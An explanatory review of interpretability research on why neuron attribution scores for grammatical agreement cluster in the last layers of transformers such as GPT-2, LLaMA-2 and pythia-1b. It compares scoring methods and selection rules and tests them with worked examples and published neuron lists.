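# Why neuron attributions for syntactic agreement concentrate in the last layers of large transformers

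## Agreement, neurons and the question of the last layers

In English, the form of a present-tense verb depends on the number of its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Language models learn this rule from raw text. To find the parts of a network that apply it, researchers can score each neuron, a small unit inside the network, by how much it contributed to the choice of the right word form. The highest scores tend to fall in the last few layers. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, searched for neurons tied to grammatical agreement in LLaMA-2 7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023. Most of those they found were in the last two or three layers, with a few in earlier layers.

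This concentration in the last layers at first seems odd, because the word "keys" shows its number in its spelling and a network could register the plural in its first layers. Earlier studies of Google's BERT model had also placed syntax in lower layers than meaning. Niu and colleagues found the same concentration in BERT's upper layers and concluded that it refuted that view. Their inference holds only if the late neurons process syntax. A neuron could also score highly because it converts a decision already made into a word, or because the scoring method favours late layers regardless of what they do.

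### Agreement as a test of grammar

Agreement means that the form of one word must match a property of another, most often its number. A verb agrees with its subject, a determiner with its noun ("that chair", not "that chairs"), and a reflexive pronoun with the noun it refers back to ("many girls insulted themselves", not "herself"). Reflexives also match in gender, so "Katherine can't help himself" is wrong. Linguists test such rules with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical property, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and the ungrammatical "These casseroles disgusts Kayla".

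Agreement is not trivial because the subject does not always stand next to its verb. In "the key to the cabinets is on the table", the noun nearest the verb is the plural "cabinets", so a program that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly write "are". A noun that stands between the subject and verb and has the opposite number is called an attractor, a term that the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) credits to Bock and Miller (1991).

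Much of the later work on grammar in neural networks follows the approach of Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They pointed out that any number of words can come between subject and verb, so a model with a fixed window of preceding words cannot get agreement right in general, and that matching the nearest noun fails on attractors. A reliable model has to recognize which nouns are singular and which are plural, and identify the subject, which depends on the structure of the sentence. Test questions are also easy to collect, because every present-tense verb in a corpus provides one with a known answer. Linzen and colleagues drew about 1.35 million from Wikipedia.

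Their network was an LSTM, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. Trained specifically to predict the verb's number, it got 0.83% of sentences wrong. Most sentences are easy, though, and even a version that received only the nouns got about 95% right. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, and with four attractors it reached 17.6%. The predominance of easy sentences also matters for the study of neurons, because on those sentences a neuron that follows the number of the nearest noun behaves identically to one that follows the number of the subject.

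*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to English grammar more broadly. Its Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. Six sets cover subject-verb agreement, eight cover determiner-noun agreement and two cover reflexives. A program generates the sentences from templates that linguists wrote, and a model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. GPT-2, then a leading model, scored 89.0% on subject-verb agreement, against 90.9% for individual human raters, and scored slightly higher than the raters on determiner-noun agreement and reflexives. By 2019 there was little doubt that transformers could handle most agreement, but how they did it was still an open question.

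*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that BLiMP's templates often yield sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already addressed the implausibility, arguing that it affects both sentences in a pair equally, so a difference in probability still comes from the grammar. This defends BLiMP as a measure of accuracy, but it is a weaker defence of using BLiMP to find neurons, since a neuron could score highly on a thousand sentences because of something in their shared template.

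Agreement is still a common test case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare ways of tracing mechanisms in Llama 3.1 8B, and *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) studies it in several languages.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector has 2,048 entries in pythia-1b, a small open model examined in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. After any layer, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's original vector, called its embedding, and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda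 and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each token has its own stream, and what a layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer removes it.

Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP. The attention block consists of several heads, and their work is to move information between tokens: a head gives weights to other positions, collects something from their residual streams and adds it to the stream at its own position. The MLP works at one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix, puts each of the resulting numbers through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by an output matrix. An MLP neuron is one of those numbers, measured after the nonlinearity and before the output matrix. Pythia-1b has 8,192 of them in each of its 16 layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings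 of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of the block as a sum over neurons:

MLP output = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

Here n is a neuron's activation and w is its row of the output matrix. The row is fixed after training, so the neuron always writes along the same direction, and only the amount varies from sentence to sentence.

After the last layer one more matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into logits, raw scores for every token in the vocabulary, which a further function turns into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logits are a sum too, with a separate term for each head and each neuron. Studies of agreement usually look at the logit difference, the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. If one sets aside the normalisation step before the unembedding, a neuron at the last token contributes this much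 directly to the difference between "is" and "are":

n × w · (v_is − v_are)

where v_is and v_are are the columns of the unembedding matrix for the two verbs. A neuron in an early layer can also act indirectly, through all the later heads and neurons that take in what it wrote. In the last layer nothing comes after, so the direct term is the neuron's whole effect. For the same reason a last-layer neuron can affect the verb only at the token where the model predicts it. At the subject, several words earlier, it has no route to the output.

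GPT-2, Llama and Pythia are decoders, which process text from left to right and predict the next token from the last one. BERT is an encoder, which takes in the whole sentence at once and fills in a masked word. After "the key to the cabinets", a decoder predicts the verb from the stream at "cabinets", which is the attractor itself, so the plural of the wrong noun is present there from the start. In an encoder, the masked verb has its own position, and words to its right can help predict it. A decoder also cannot choose between "those" and "that" based on a later noun, so Niu and colleagues left out BLiMP sets that require this for GPT-2 and LLaMA-2.

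### Three jobs, and where to draw the line

According to Yao and colleagues, a minimal mechanism for agreement must recognise and store the subject's number, transport it to the prediction position, and license the matching verb form. The requirement that Linzen and colleagues stressed, finding the subject among the nouns, fits best with transport, because a head that carries number to the verb has to take it from "key" and not from "cabinets". The three jobs are therefore detecting a noun's number, selecting the right noun and transporting its number, and licensing the verb form.

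Researchers often ask whether the late layers compute agreement or only format the output. The answer depends on whether selecting the number and moving it to the prediction position count as computation or formatting. In pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues traced a route that starts with neurons at the subject, crosses to the prediction position through one attention head in layer 13 (the layers run from 0 to 15), and ends with neurons in layers 14 and 15. If computing the number means detecting it, the computation starts early, at the subject, and the last three layers only deliver the result. If it means settling which number the verb must have, the computation finishes in layer 13, close to the top.

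It makes more sense to count selection as computation, since finding the subject is what made agreement interesting to study. On this division, the model has computed the number once the subject's number is present at the prediction position in a form that later layers can use. Output-side processing is whatever then turns that number into a preference for "is" or "are".

In a short sentence such as "the parents are", the subject is the last token before the verb, so the model can compute agreement within a single residual stream, without moving number information between positions. Evidence about where that movement ends has to come from sentences that separate the subject from the verb, preferably with an attractor in between.

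### Three explanations and their predictions

In the output-side processing explanation, grammatical number is already determined when the last layers begin, and their neurons use it to promote or suppress particular verb forms. This fits what is known about late layers in general. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted and swapped layers in several model families and proposed that models build up features in the first half and begin to convert them into next-token predictions after about the halfway point. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that almost all the late neurons that recur across separately trained models raise the probability of a set of tokens, lower it, or split the vocabulary in two. Neither result is specifically about agreement, and Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative and expect individual kinds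 of token to depart from the general pattern.

According to the late-computation explanation, the last layers themselves determine the verb's number. MLP neurons cannot fetch information from other tokens, so either late attention heads select the number or late neurons resolve a conflict between signals that have already arrived. The second possibility is plausible because the residual stream at "cabinets" holds its own plural signal and receives a singular one from "key", and the model must favor the singular to produce the correct verb.

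The remaining explanation is that the pattern comes from how and where researchers take the scores. Lad and colleagues found that the size of each MLP's contribution to the residual stream grows with depth and peaks in the final layers in all 11 models they checked. Larger outputs can produce larger scores, regardless of what the neurons do. The choice of unit also matters. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer units to account for agreement when they counted neurons before the output matrix than when they counted entries of the MLP's output.

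The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Test | Output-side processing | Late computation | Effect of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the number signal at the prediction position just before the last layers | The verb form flips | The verb form mostly stays, because later layers settle the number afresh | No prediction |
| Remove the high-scoring late neurons | The preference for the right form weakens on all kinds of sentence | Errors rise mainly on sentences with attractors | The loss is smaller than the scores suggest |
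| Change the score or the token where one takes it | Late neurons still matter at the prediction position | Late neurons still matter at the prediction position | The peak moves or flattens |
| Score neurons for choices other than agreement, such as facts | Late peak again | No reason to expect a late peak | Late peak again |

The table omits one test, whether a last-layer neuron writes a vector that favours "are" over "is", because a positive result would not prove output-side processing. Every neuron in the last layer acts on the output directly, including one that has just determined the number. It is more informative to test whether the neuron responds to a number that has already been determined or to the clash between subject and attractor.

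Niu and colleagues found that BERT's neurons for facts are in the same top layers as those for determiner-noun agreement. This makes it less likely that the late peak reflects something special about grammar, but it could still reflect either output-side processing or an effect of scoring. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) used a different measure on GPT-2. They set one neuron at a time to the value it would have if the subject had the opposite number, and recorded the change in the verb's probabilities. When subject and verb were adjacent, the effects rose through to the top layers. When one or more words came between them, the effects peaked in the upper-middle layers and fell to zero at the top. The late peak therefore depends at least partly on the measure and the sentence.

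More than one explanation can be true of the same model. Neurons in the last layers may strongly affect the verb form, as their scores indicate, while the same scoring method misses neurons at the subject that contributed earlier in the computation.

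## How attribution scores are computed and what pushes them towards late layers

The most reliable way to find out what a neuron contributes is to change its activation, run the model again and measure how the output changes. Pythia-1b has 131,072 MLP neurons, so this would take 131,072 runs for every token of every sentence. Most researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes, and a single backward pass computes the gradients for all neurons.

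The methods differ in which output they measure, which activation they compare a neuron's activation with, and whether they include effects that pass through later layers. Each choice can change how high early and late neurons rank.

### Replacing one activation

The natural indirect effect, which Finlayson and colleagues used on GPT-2, needs no gradients. They started from a prompt such as "The mother behind the cars" and computed a ratio:

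y = p(wrong verb form) / p(right verb form)

A value below 1 means that the model prefers the right form. They then ran the model on the same prompt with the subject's number swapped ("The mothers behind the cars") and recorded the activation of one neuron. Finally they ran the original prompt again, forced that neuron alone to take the recorded value, and computed:

natural indirect effect = y(neuron changed) / y(original) − 1

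If y rises from 0.05 to 0.06, for example, the effect is 0.2. The effects are averaged over prompts and verbs. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) explains that "natural" means the neuron takes a value it would have on another real input, rather than a constant such as 0, which it might never reach on real text.

The ratio depends only on the logit difference, since y = e^(−logit difference). If the swap lowers the logit difference by d, the effect is e^d − 1. This is close to d when d is small but grows much faster than d when d is large. A drop of 0.1 gives an effect of 0.105, and a drop of 2.0 gives 6.4.

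In that study, Finlayson and colleagues counted 768 neurons per layer in GPT-2 Small, which is the number of entries in each token's vector. These neurons are not the hidden units of the MLP, which usually has several times as many. The choice of unit affects where the high scores fall.

Activation patching is the general name for this operation, for any component and any output measure. Researchers often treat its results as the true effects and judge methods that need less compute by how closely they match those results.

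### Integrated gradients

The score behind the late concentration in LLaMA-2 comes from research on facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, wanted to find the neurons with which BERT completes a sentence such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Let n be a neuron's actual activation, and let P(z) be the probability of the right word when one sets the neuron to z. Their score is:

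score = n × ∫₀¹ P′(αn) dα

P′ is the slope of the probability with respect to the neuron's activation. Since computing the integral exactly is impractical, they approximated it in 20 steps. They set the neuron to 1/20 of its activation, then 2/20, and so on up to the full value, computed the slope at each step, and multiplied the average slope by n. Niu and colleagues used the same formula for grammar, but replaced the probability of "Dublin" with that of a word such as "those".

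The method averages slopes because a single slope can understate a neuron's effect. Probabilities level off near 1, so the slope is small once a neuron has raised the probability close to 1. Suppose a neuron raises the probability of "are" from 0.60 to 0.98, and its effect on the log-odds is linear. Multiplying the slope at 0.98 by the activation gives 0.07, while the true effect is 0.38. Averaging the slopes as the activation rises from zero to its actual value, then multiplying by that value, gives 0.38.

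Because the formula moves only one neuron, the integral has a simple exact value:

score = P(n) − P(0)

A neuron's attribution score estimates how much probability the model would lose if the neuron were ablated by setting it to zero. The score includes every route from the neuron to the output, including those through later layers. The formula itself therefore doesn't favour late neurons, and any tilt towards them must come from how researchers apply it. For example, Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the masked token, which leaves out whatever happens at other words.

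When the method was applied to facts, setting the neurons it selected to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons that Dai and colleagues selected by activation alone. Most of the neurons the method selected were in the topmost layers of the 12-layer BERT model.

Arora and colleagues used a version that compares two sentences. Let n* be the neuron's activation on the sentence with the opposite number, and let m(z) be the logit difference when one sets the neuron to z:

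score = (n − n*) × ∫₀¹ m′(n* + α(n − n*)) dα

They approximated this integral in 10 steps. Its exact value is m(n) − m(n*), the result of activation patching with the logit difference as the output measure.

The baseline, where the path starts, determines which neurons can have a nonzero score. A neuron that is equally active on "the key" and "the keys" has n = n*, so its paired score is zero, but with a zero baseline it may score highly. Conversely, a neuron that fires only on plurals has near-zero activation on a singular sentence, so its zero-baseline score is also near zero, even though its inactivity distinguishes the singular from the plural. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024), a study of factual knowledge, objects to the zero baseline for this reason, arguing that neurons with zero activation still contain information.

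In practice the baseline may matter little for agreement. Yao and colleagues scored pythia-1b's neurons both ways, using a faster method than integrated gradients. The two rankings had the same top 50 neurons in the same order and shared 944 of the top 1,024. The sentences contained equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, so a neuron that was inactive on half of them could still have a high average because of the other half.

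### Relevance patching

A cheaper estimate of activation patching uses only one slope, taken at the neuron's actual activation. This is attribution patching:

score = (n* − n) × m′(n)

The sign is reversed because the formula estimates the effect of moving the neuron to n*. Attribution patching is fast but can fail badly in deep models. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 100 pairs of sentences in which a model has to work out which of two people receives an object. For whole MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, its estimates had almost no correlation (0.006) with the results of actual activation patching.

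Their alternative, relevance patching or RelP, reached a correlation of 0.956 on the same test. It has the same form but takes the slope on a simplified copy of the model:

score = (n − n*) × m′_frozen(n)

Arora and colleagues used this version, with the sign chosen so that a positive score means support for the correct verb. With a zero baseline, n replaces (n − n*).

The forward run stays as it was. Only the backward pass changes, and there the method treats three quantities as constants:

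- The scaling factor in each normalisation step. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own size, and RelP holds the divisor fixed.
- The gate inside the MLP's nonlinear function. The usual functions, GELU and SiLU, multiply their input by a factor that itself depends on the input. RelP keeps the factor at the value it had in the forward run.
- The attention weights. A head's output becomes a fixed weighted sum of what it collects from other tokens.

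In GPT-2 and Pythia this makes the whole backward pass linear. Llama's MLPs need one more rule, because each of their neurons multiplies two linear functions of the residual stream. Suppose the two functions give 2 and 3, with the gate factor at 1, so the neuron's activation is 6. Multiplying the input by the gradient gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, twice the right amount. The half rule divides the gradient by two at each such product. Without it, a score would double at each MLP on its path, so after ten MLPs it would be about a thousand times too large. Early neurons have the most MLPs above them, so leaving out the half rule would push the ranking towards early layers.

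Freezing the attention weights has the opposite effect. When several nouns compete, an attention head selects the subject by giving it a large weight. An early neuron might mark "key" as the subject so that a later head attends to it, but with the weights frozen, that contribution does not appear in the neuron's score. RelP can therefore undercount neurons that help select the subject, which is the part of agreement most worth calling computation. The omission does not seem to distort which neurons rank highest in pythia-1b, where Yao and colleagues found that RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons.

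### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution leaves out every effect that passes through a later layer. Its formula is the one already given for a neuron's direct contribution to "is" over "are", with the final normalisation step now included:

score = n × w · (v_right − v_wrong) / s

Here s is the scaling factor of the final normalisation step, held at its actual value. The same formula works for an attention head if the head's output replaces n × w. Computing the scores requires no gradient, and because the logits are a sum over components, the scores add up to the logit difference.

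The drawback is that a component gets no score for its effects on later components. If an early neuron's output activates a late neuron, the late one gets credit for the whole resulting contribution. A neuron at the subject scores exactly zero whenever the model predicts the verb at another token, however much the prediction depends on that neuron.

### Forty early neurons and two late ones

A made-up example shows how far the methods can diverge. The logit difference on a sentence is 4.0. Forty early neurons contribute 0.1 each, and their combined effect of 4.0 passes entirely through two late neurons, which contribute 2.0 each. Removing either group brings the logit difference to zero, so the two stages matter equally.

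The table gives the score of a single neuron from each stage. Contributions are relative to whichever baseline the method uses. The probability is computed over only two verb forms, so a logit difference of 4.0 gives the correct form a probability of 98.2%.

| Score | One early neuron | One late neuron | Early as a share of late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in logit difference, all routes | 0.1 | 2.0 | 5% |
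| Change in probability of the right word, all routes | 0.0019 | 0.101 | 1.8% |
| Natural indirect effect | 0.105 | 6.39 | 1.6% |
| Direct logit attribution | 0 | 2.0 | 0% |

In the first row, the scores are correct and sum to 4.0 for each stage. The early stage still looks unimportant to anyone who reads only the top of the list, because its contribution is divided among twenty times as many neurons.

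Niu and colleagues' selection rule removes the early stage altogether. For each prompt, they identified the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score. They then kept the neurons that passed this cutoff on at least 70% of the prompts, raising or lowering that percentage five points at a time until two to five neurons remained. In the example, the highest score is 2.0, so the cutoff is 0.4. All forty early neurons score 0.1 and fail, which leaves two late neurons.

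Lowering the 70% requirement would not restore the early neurons, because they fall below the 20% threshold on every prompt. If four early neurons had contributed 1.0 each, all four would have passed, even though the early stage's total contribution would have been no larger. The cutoff therefore favors stages in which a few neurons make most of the contribution.

The rule made sense for its original purpose. Dai and colleagues, who introduced these thresholds, wanted to find a handful of neurons specific to one fact. They looked for neurons shared across differently worded prompts to filter out those that responded to the wording or the syntax. They did not intend the result as a complete list of the neurons involved.

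Real scores are less lopsided than the example. Arora and colleagues list the highest-scoring neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". The top neuron is in layer 30 (the layers run from 0 to 31) and scores 0.516. Niu and colleagues' cutoff, 20% of the maximum, would therefore be 0.103. It would keep about 20 neurons at the prediction position, in layers 21 to 31, but only two at the subject, in layers 17 and 19. This would reduce the earlier stage in this model without quite eliminating it.

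### Other choices that favour late layers

Niu and colleagues measured the probability of one word, which depends on both the choice of verb form and everything else that makes the word likely. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.20 and "is" 0.05, with the rest going to other words. A late neuron that adds 1 to the logits of both verbs raises "are" to 0.38. The neuron gets a high score even though it contributes nothing to agreement, since the logit difference between the verbs is unchanged. Such neurons are likely to be common in late layers, where many neurons promote whole sets of words.

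Something similar happened when Niu and colleagues searched BERT for the neurons behind "this", "that", "these" and "those". One neuron in the last layer turned up for 85% of the noun pairs with "that" and for none with "this". Both words are singular, so the neuron evidently tracked the word rather than its number. To exclude such neurons, they looked for neurons shared by the two singular words or by the two plural words, and then tested whether suppressing those neurons changed the model's behaviour. These steps do more to keep word-specific neurons out of the final set of number neurons than out of a simple count of high scores by layer.

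Using probability also changes the relative size of scores, depending on how probable the word is under the model. In the example, a late neuron contributes 20 times as much to the logit difference as an early one. With probability, the ratio is about 55 when the word's probability is 98% and about 9 when it is very low. Even at 9, an early neuron would reach only 11% of the maximum and miss the cutoff.

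Counting only direct effects favours late layers most obviously. In the example, a method that includes all routes instead assigns 4.0 each to the early and late stages, a total of 8.0 for a logit difference of 4.0. Yao and colleagues conclude that no choice is clearly unbiased, because counting direct effects underweights neurons that work through later MLPs, and counting total effects can credit two stages for the same contribution.

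They settled on an intermediate version of RelP, in which gradients could pass through attention heads but not through other MLPs. A neuron at the subject could still score if a head carried its signal to the prediction position and wrote it directly to the output. When they also let gradients through the MLPs, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did. In pythia-1b, the choice therefore has little effect on which neurons rank highest but largely determines which weaker neurons appear below them. Anyone searching for many small early contributions would have to look among those weaker neurons.

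Yao and colleagues eventually built a small circuit of 18 neurons, ten of them at the subject. All 18 were in the top 35 under both versions. If the ten subject neurons had affected the output only through late neurons, as in the example, they could not have ranked so high with MLP routes blocked. So in this model, a good part of the number signal must reach the output directly from an attention head.

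Noisy gradients are a less certain source of bias. The gradient for an early neuron depends on every layer above it, so errors can accumulate, while a neuron in the last layer has only the final normalisation and the unembedding above it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that attribution patching in GPT-2 Small was noticeably unreliable for the first MLP. But noise can make an early score too high as easily as too low. It favours late layers mainly when a selection rule requires high scores on most prompts, because neurons with erratic scores fail it.

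How much the noise matters also depends on the task. Arora and colleagues compared methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well a method finds the connections between whole heads and MLPs that a given behaviour depends on. The simple slopes that failed badly in GPT-2 Large were good enough there: on Llama 3.1, attribution patching and RelP both had an average error of 0.08, while two versions of integrated gradients had 0.10 and 0.16.

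### Activations and outputs

Even with the same scoring method and model, the layer where scores peak can depend on which part of the MLP is scored. Arora and colleagues applied paired integrated gradients to Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many of the top 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units fell in each layer. The top entries of the MLP's output vector were concentrated in the last two layers, while the top MLP neuron activations were spread more evenly across layers. Residual stream scores skewed somewhat towards later layers, and attention output scores were high in a few scattered layers.

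Activations and outputs describe the same MLP, so the contrast needs explaining. Each entry of the output vector mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. If g is the vector of slopes for the output entries, the scores for a whole layer come to the same total in either unit:

Σ (change in n) × (w · g) = (Σ (change in n) × w) · g

The left side adds up the scores of the neurons, and the right side adds up the scores of the output entries. The identity is exact for methods that use a single slope, such as RelP, and approximate for integrated gradients. Changing the unit therefore changes how a layer's total is divided, and so which units rank highest, but not the importance of the layer as a whole.

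Attribution is spread unevenly across MLP activations. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages individual neurons to specialize during training. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of units a privileged basis. The entries of the output vector have no comparable pressure to specialize, so a signal there can point in any direction and spread over all of them. If a neuron in pythia-1b contributes 2.0 to the logit difference and its output is spread evenly over 2,048 entries, each entry scores about 0.001.

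With outputs, few entries stand out within a layer, so the ranking mostly reflects how much each layer contributes as a whole. This gives an advantage to the last layers, where Lad and colleagues found the largest MLP outputs. With activations, one strong neuron in a middle layer can rank near the top even if thousands of others in that layer contribute nothing. Arora and colleagues propose that the privileged basis explains why activations need smaller circuits, but they did not test whether it also explains which layers rank highest. Their data fit that explanation, since activation scores had a wider spread and more outliers than the scores of the other units.

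Niu and colleagues scored activations, so the choice of unit cannot explain the late concentration they reported in LLaMA-2. Their 20% cutoff and their use of a single word's probability remain possible causes. But the choice of unit complicates comparisons with Finlayson and colleagues, who treated the entries of a layer's vector as neurons. If different layers stand out in the two studies, the difference could come from the units, the measure, the sentences or the models.

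### Testing the selected neurons

A ranking is only an estimate, so researchers test it by building a circuit from the top-scoring units and intervening on the model. Arora and colleagues used two measures. Let m(C) be the logit difference when every unit outside the circuit C takes its average activation, m(M) the logit difference of the intact model, and m(∅) the logit difference when all units take their averages. Then:

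faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness is the same fraction computed for the units outside the circuit. It measures how much of the behaviour remains when we ablate the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it produces all of the behaviour by itself, and a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour remains without it.

The example with 42 neurons shows why both completeness and faithfulness are needed. A circuit of only the two late neurons has a completeness of 0, the ideal score, because ablating them destroys the whole preference. Its faithfulness is also 0, the worst score, because the late neurons receive no information about number to pass on when the forty early neurons are held at their averages. Dai and colleagues and Niu and colleagues suppressed the selected neurons and watched the probability fall. That method resembles the completeness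 test and would not reveal that the early neurons were missing from the circuit.

To compare RelP with integrated gradients, Arora and colleagues ranked units on 300 sentence pairs for each of four constructions and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. The constructions ranged from "The parents are" to sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb. On MLP activations, RelP needed about 200 neurons to come close to perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at different tokens separately. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to achieve the same result, and used 10 backward passes instead of one. RelP also did better when the researchers used a zero baseline instead of the paired sentences.

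These circuits contain only MLP neurons, and the attention heads stay active during the test. The 200 neurons therefore account only for the MLPs' contribution to agreement, while moving information about grammatical number between tokens still depends on the attention heads.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a smaller difference between the methods. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, RelP and integrated gradients produced circuits of comparable faithfulness on three agreement constructions, with RelP somewhat ahead for circuits of neurons. These neuron circuits also needed far more neurons, roughly 1,500 to account for half of the model's performance. Most of the performance could be accounted for by about 100 features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a layer's vector as a larger set of mostly inactive units. Arora and colleagues point out that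 earlier comparisons of this kind had counted MLP outputs as neurons. This probably explains much of the gap between 1,500 and 200 neurons, although the models also differ.

Niu and colleagues stop their search at two to five neurons, far fewer than either figure. If agreement in LLaMA-2 requires a number of neurons similar to the 200 it requires in Llama 3.1 8B, their lists contain only a small part of the mechanism, and the layers of the listed neurons may not be typical of the rest.

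## Where agreement neurons are found in decoder models

Niu and colleagues published the most detailed record of individual agreement neurons in decoders, an appendix of lists for the 12-layer version of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B. Each search stopped at two to five neurons, but they ran many searches and collected the neurons that recurred, so some lists are longer. There are separate lists for singular and plural, and for each BLiMP set. The table merges them by type of agreement and counts each neuron once. Layers are numbered from 0, and the number of neurons in each layer is in brackets.

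| Agreement | GPT-2, layers 0–11 | In last two layers | LLaMA-2 7B, layers 0–31 | In last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb | 0 (1), 6 (1), 10 (6), 11 (7) | 13 of 15 | 17 (1), 30 (1), 31 (8) | 9 of 10 |
| Determiner-noun | 0 (26), 3 (1), 5 (1), 6 (2), 7 (2), 8 (3), 9 (5), 10 (12), 11 (10) | 22 of 62 | 2 (1), 5 (1), 15 (2), 29 (1), 30 (22), 31 (10) | 32 of 37 |
| Reflexive | 0 (2), 8 (2), 9 (1), 10 (3), 11 (5) | 8 of 13 | 0 (1), 29 (1), 30 (3), 31 (9) | 12 of 14 |

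In LLaMA-2, agreement neurons concentrate in the last layers for all three types of agreement. GPT-2 clearly shows this pattern only for subject-verb agreement. For determiner-noun agreement, GPT-2's largest group of neurons is in the first layer.

### What the lists contain

The four subject-verb sets differ in difficulty. In two, the subject comes right before the verb, as in "Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald". In the other two, an attractor noun comes between them, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". GPT-2 has the same five singular neurons and the same ten plural neurons in all four sets. LLaMA-2 has one singular neuron, in layer 31, which is the same in all four sets, but its plural neurons vary a little.

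The GPT-2 lists contain no extra neurons for sentences with attractors, although we would expect some if late neurons resolved the clash between subject and attractor. This is only weak evidence against the late-computation explanation, because the lists include just the strongest neurons and many weaker ones could resolve the clash together.

Some neurons appear on lists that would be inconsistent if the neurons tracked grammatical number. Neuron 5279 in layer 30 of LLaMA-2 is on eight of the model's 20 lists: four for plural verbs, two for singular nouns, one for singular reflexives and one for masculine reflexives. The favoured words, such as "have", "store" and "himself", don't end in -s, while "has", "stores" and "themselves" do. The neuron may therefore respond to the spelling of the next word rather than to grammatical number. The lists alone cannot establish this, but a neuron that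 favours words without a final -s would be doing output-side processing.

GPT-2's layer-0 neurons probably appear on the lists because the determiner and noun are often adjacent. In half of the determiner-noun sets, the noun comes straight after the determiner ("this mouse"), and in the other half an adjective separates them ("those lucky guys"). Each half has 48 entries on the GPT-2 lists, counting a neuron each time it appears. Layer 0 accounts for 25 of the 48 entries when the determiner and noun are adjacent, but only three when an adjective separates them.

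When the determiner is the last word of the prompt, its grammatical number is already in the embedding at the prediction position, so a first-layer neuron can respond to "this" and favour singular nouns without attention. After "those lucky", the last token has no number, so the model must first move the number over from "those", and a first-layer neuron can contribute little. Adjacency is not the only factor, however, because most of the 25 entries come from the set with regular nouns and only four from the set with irregular ones.

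The layer-0 neurons also come from searches that worked poorly. Niu and colleagues measured how similar the pattern of scores was from prompt to prompt, on a scale from 0 (unrelated patterns) to 1 (the same pattern every time). To do this they scaled each prompt's list of scores to length 1, stacked the lists into a matrix and took its largest singular value σ₁. With n prompts, the measure is:

R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

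For the regular adjacent set, GPT-2 scored 0.15 and LLaMA-2 0.24. Under the original requirement that a neuron pass the cutoff on 70% of prompts, the GPT-2 searches found 0.06 neurons on average, so nearly all of them found none. Niu and colleagues had to lower the requirement to 45% on average before enough neurons qualified. GPT-2 may handle these short phrases with many neurons, and with different ones for different nouns, in which case a list of the neurons that qualify describes it badly.

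### Do facts and syntax occupy the same layers?

Niu and colleagues concluded that syntactic and factual information do not occupy different layers, and suggested that one mechanism may handle both. Their layer-by-layer comparison of the two uses BERT. For the decoders, they give the layers of the agreement neurons but not of the fact neurons, so the lists above cover only the syntactic half of the comparison.

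In LLaMA-2, the consistency of the scores for facts, measured by R², ranged from 0.16 to 0.80 across kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a country's capital. The determiner-noun sets fell inside that range, at 0.24 to 0.48. In GPT-2, the determiner-noun sets had R² values between 0.15 and 0.24, lower than every kind of fact. The parallel between facts and syntax is therefore weaker in GPT-2 than in LLaMA-2.

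The same paper includes a second experiment on depth, which gives a different picture. Niu and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues (2022) had applied to facts. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store all of its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embedding of the subject, which usually spoils the prediction.
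3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one stored activation at one token and layer, and measure how much of the right word's probability returns.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, restoring MLP outputs helped subject-verb agreement most in layers 30 to 35, about two-thirds of the way up rather than at the top. Restoring attention outputs helped most at around layer 25.

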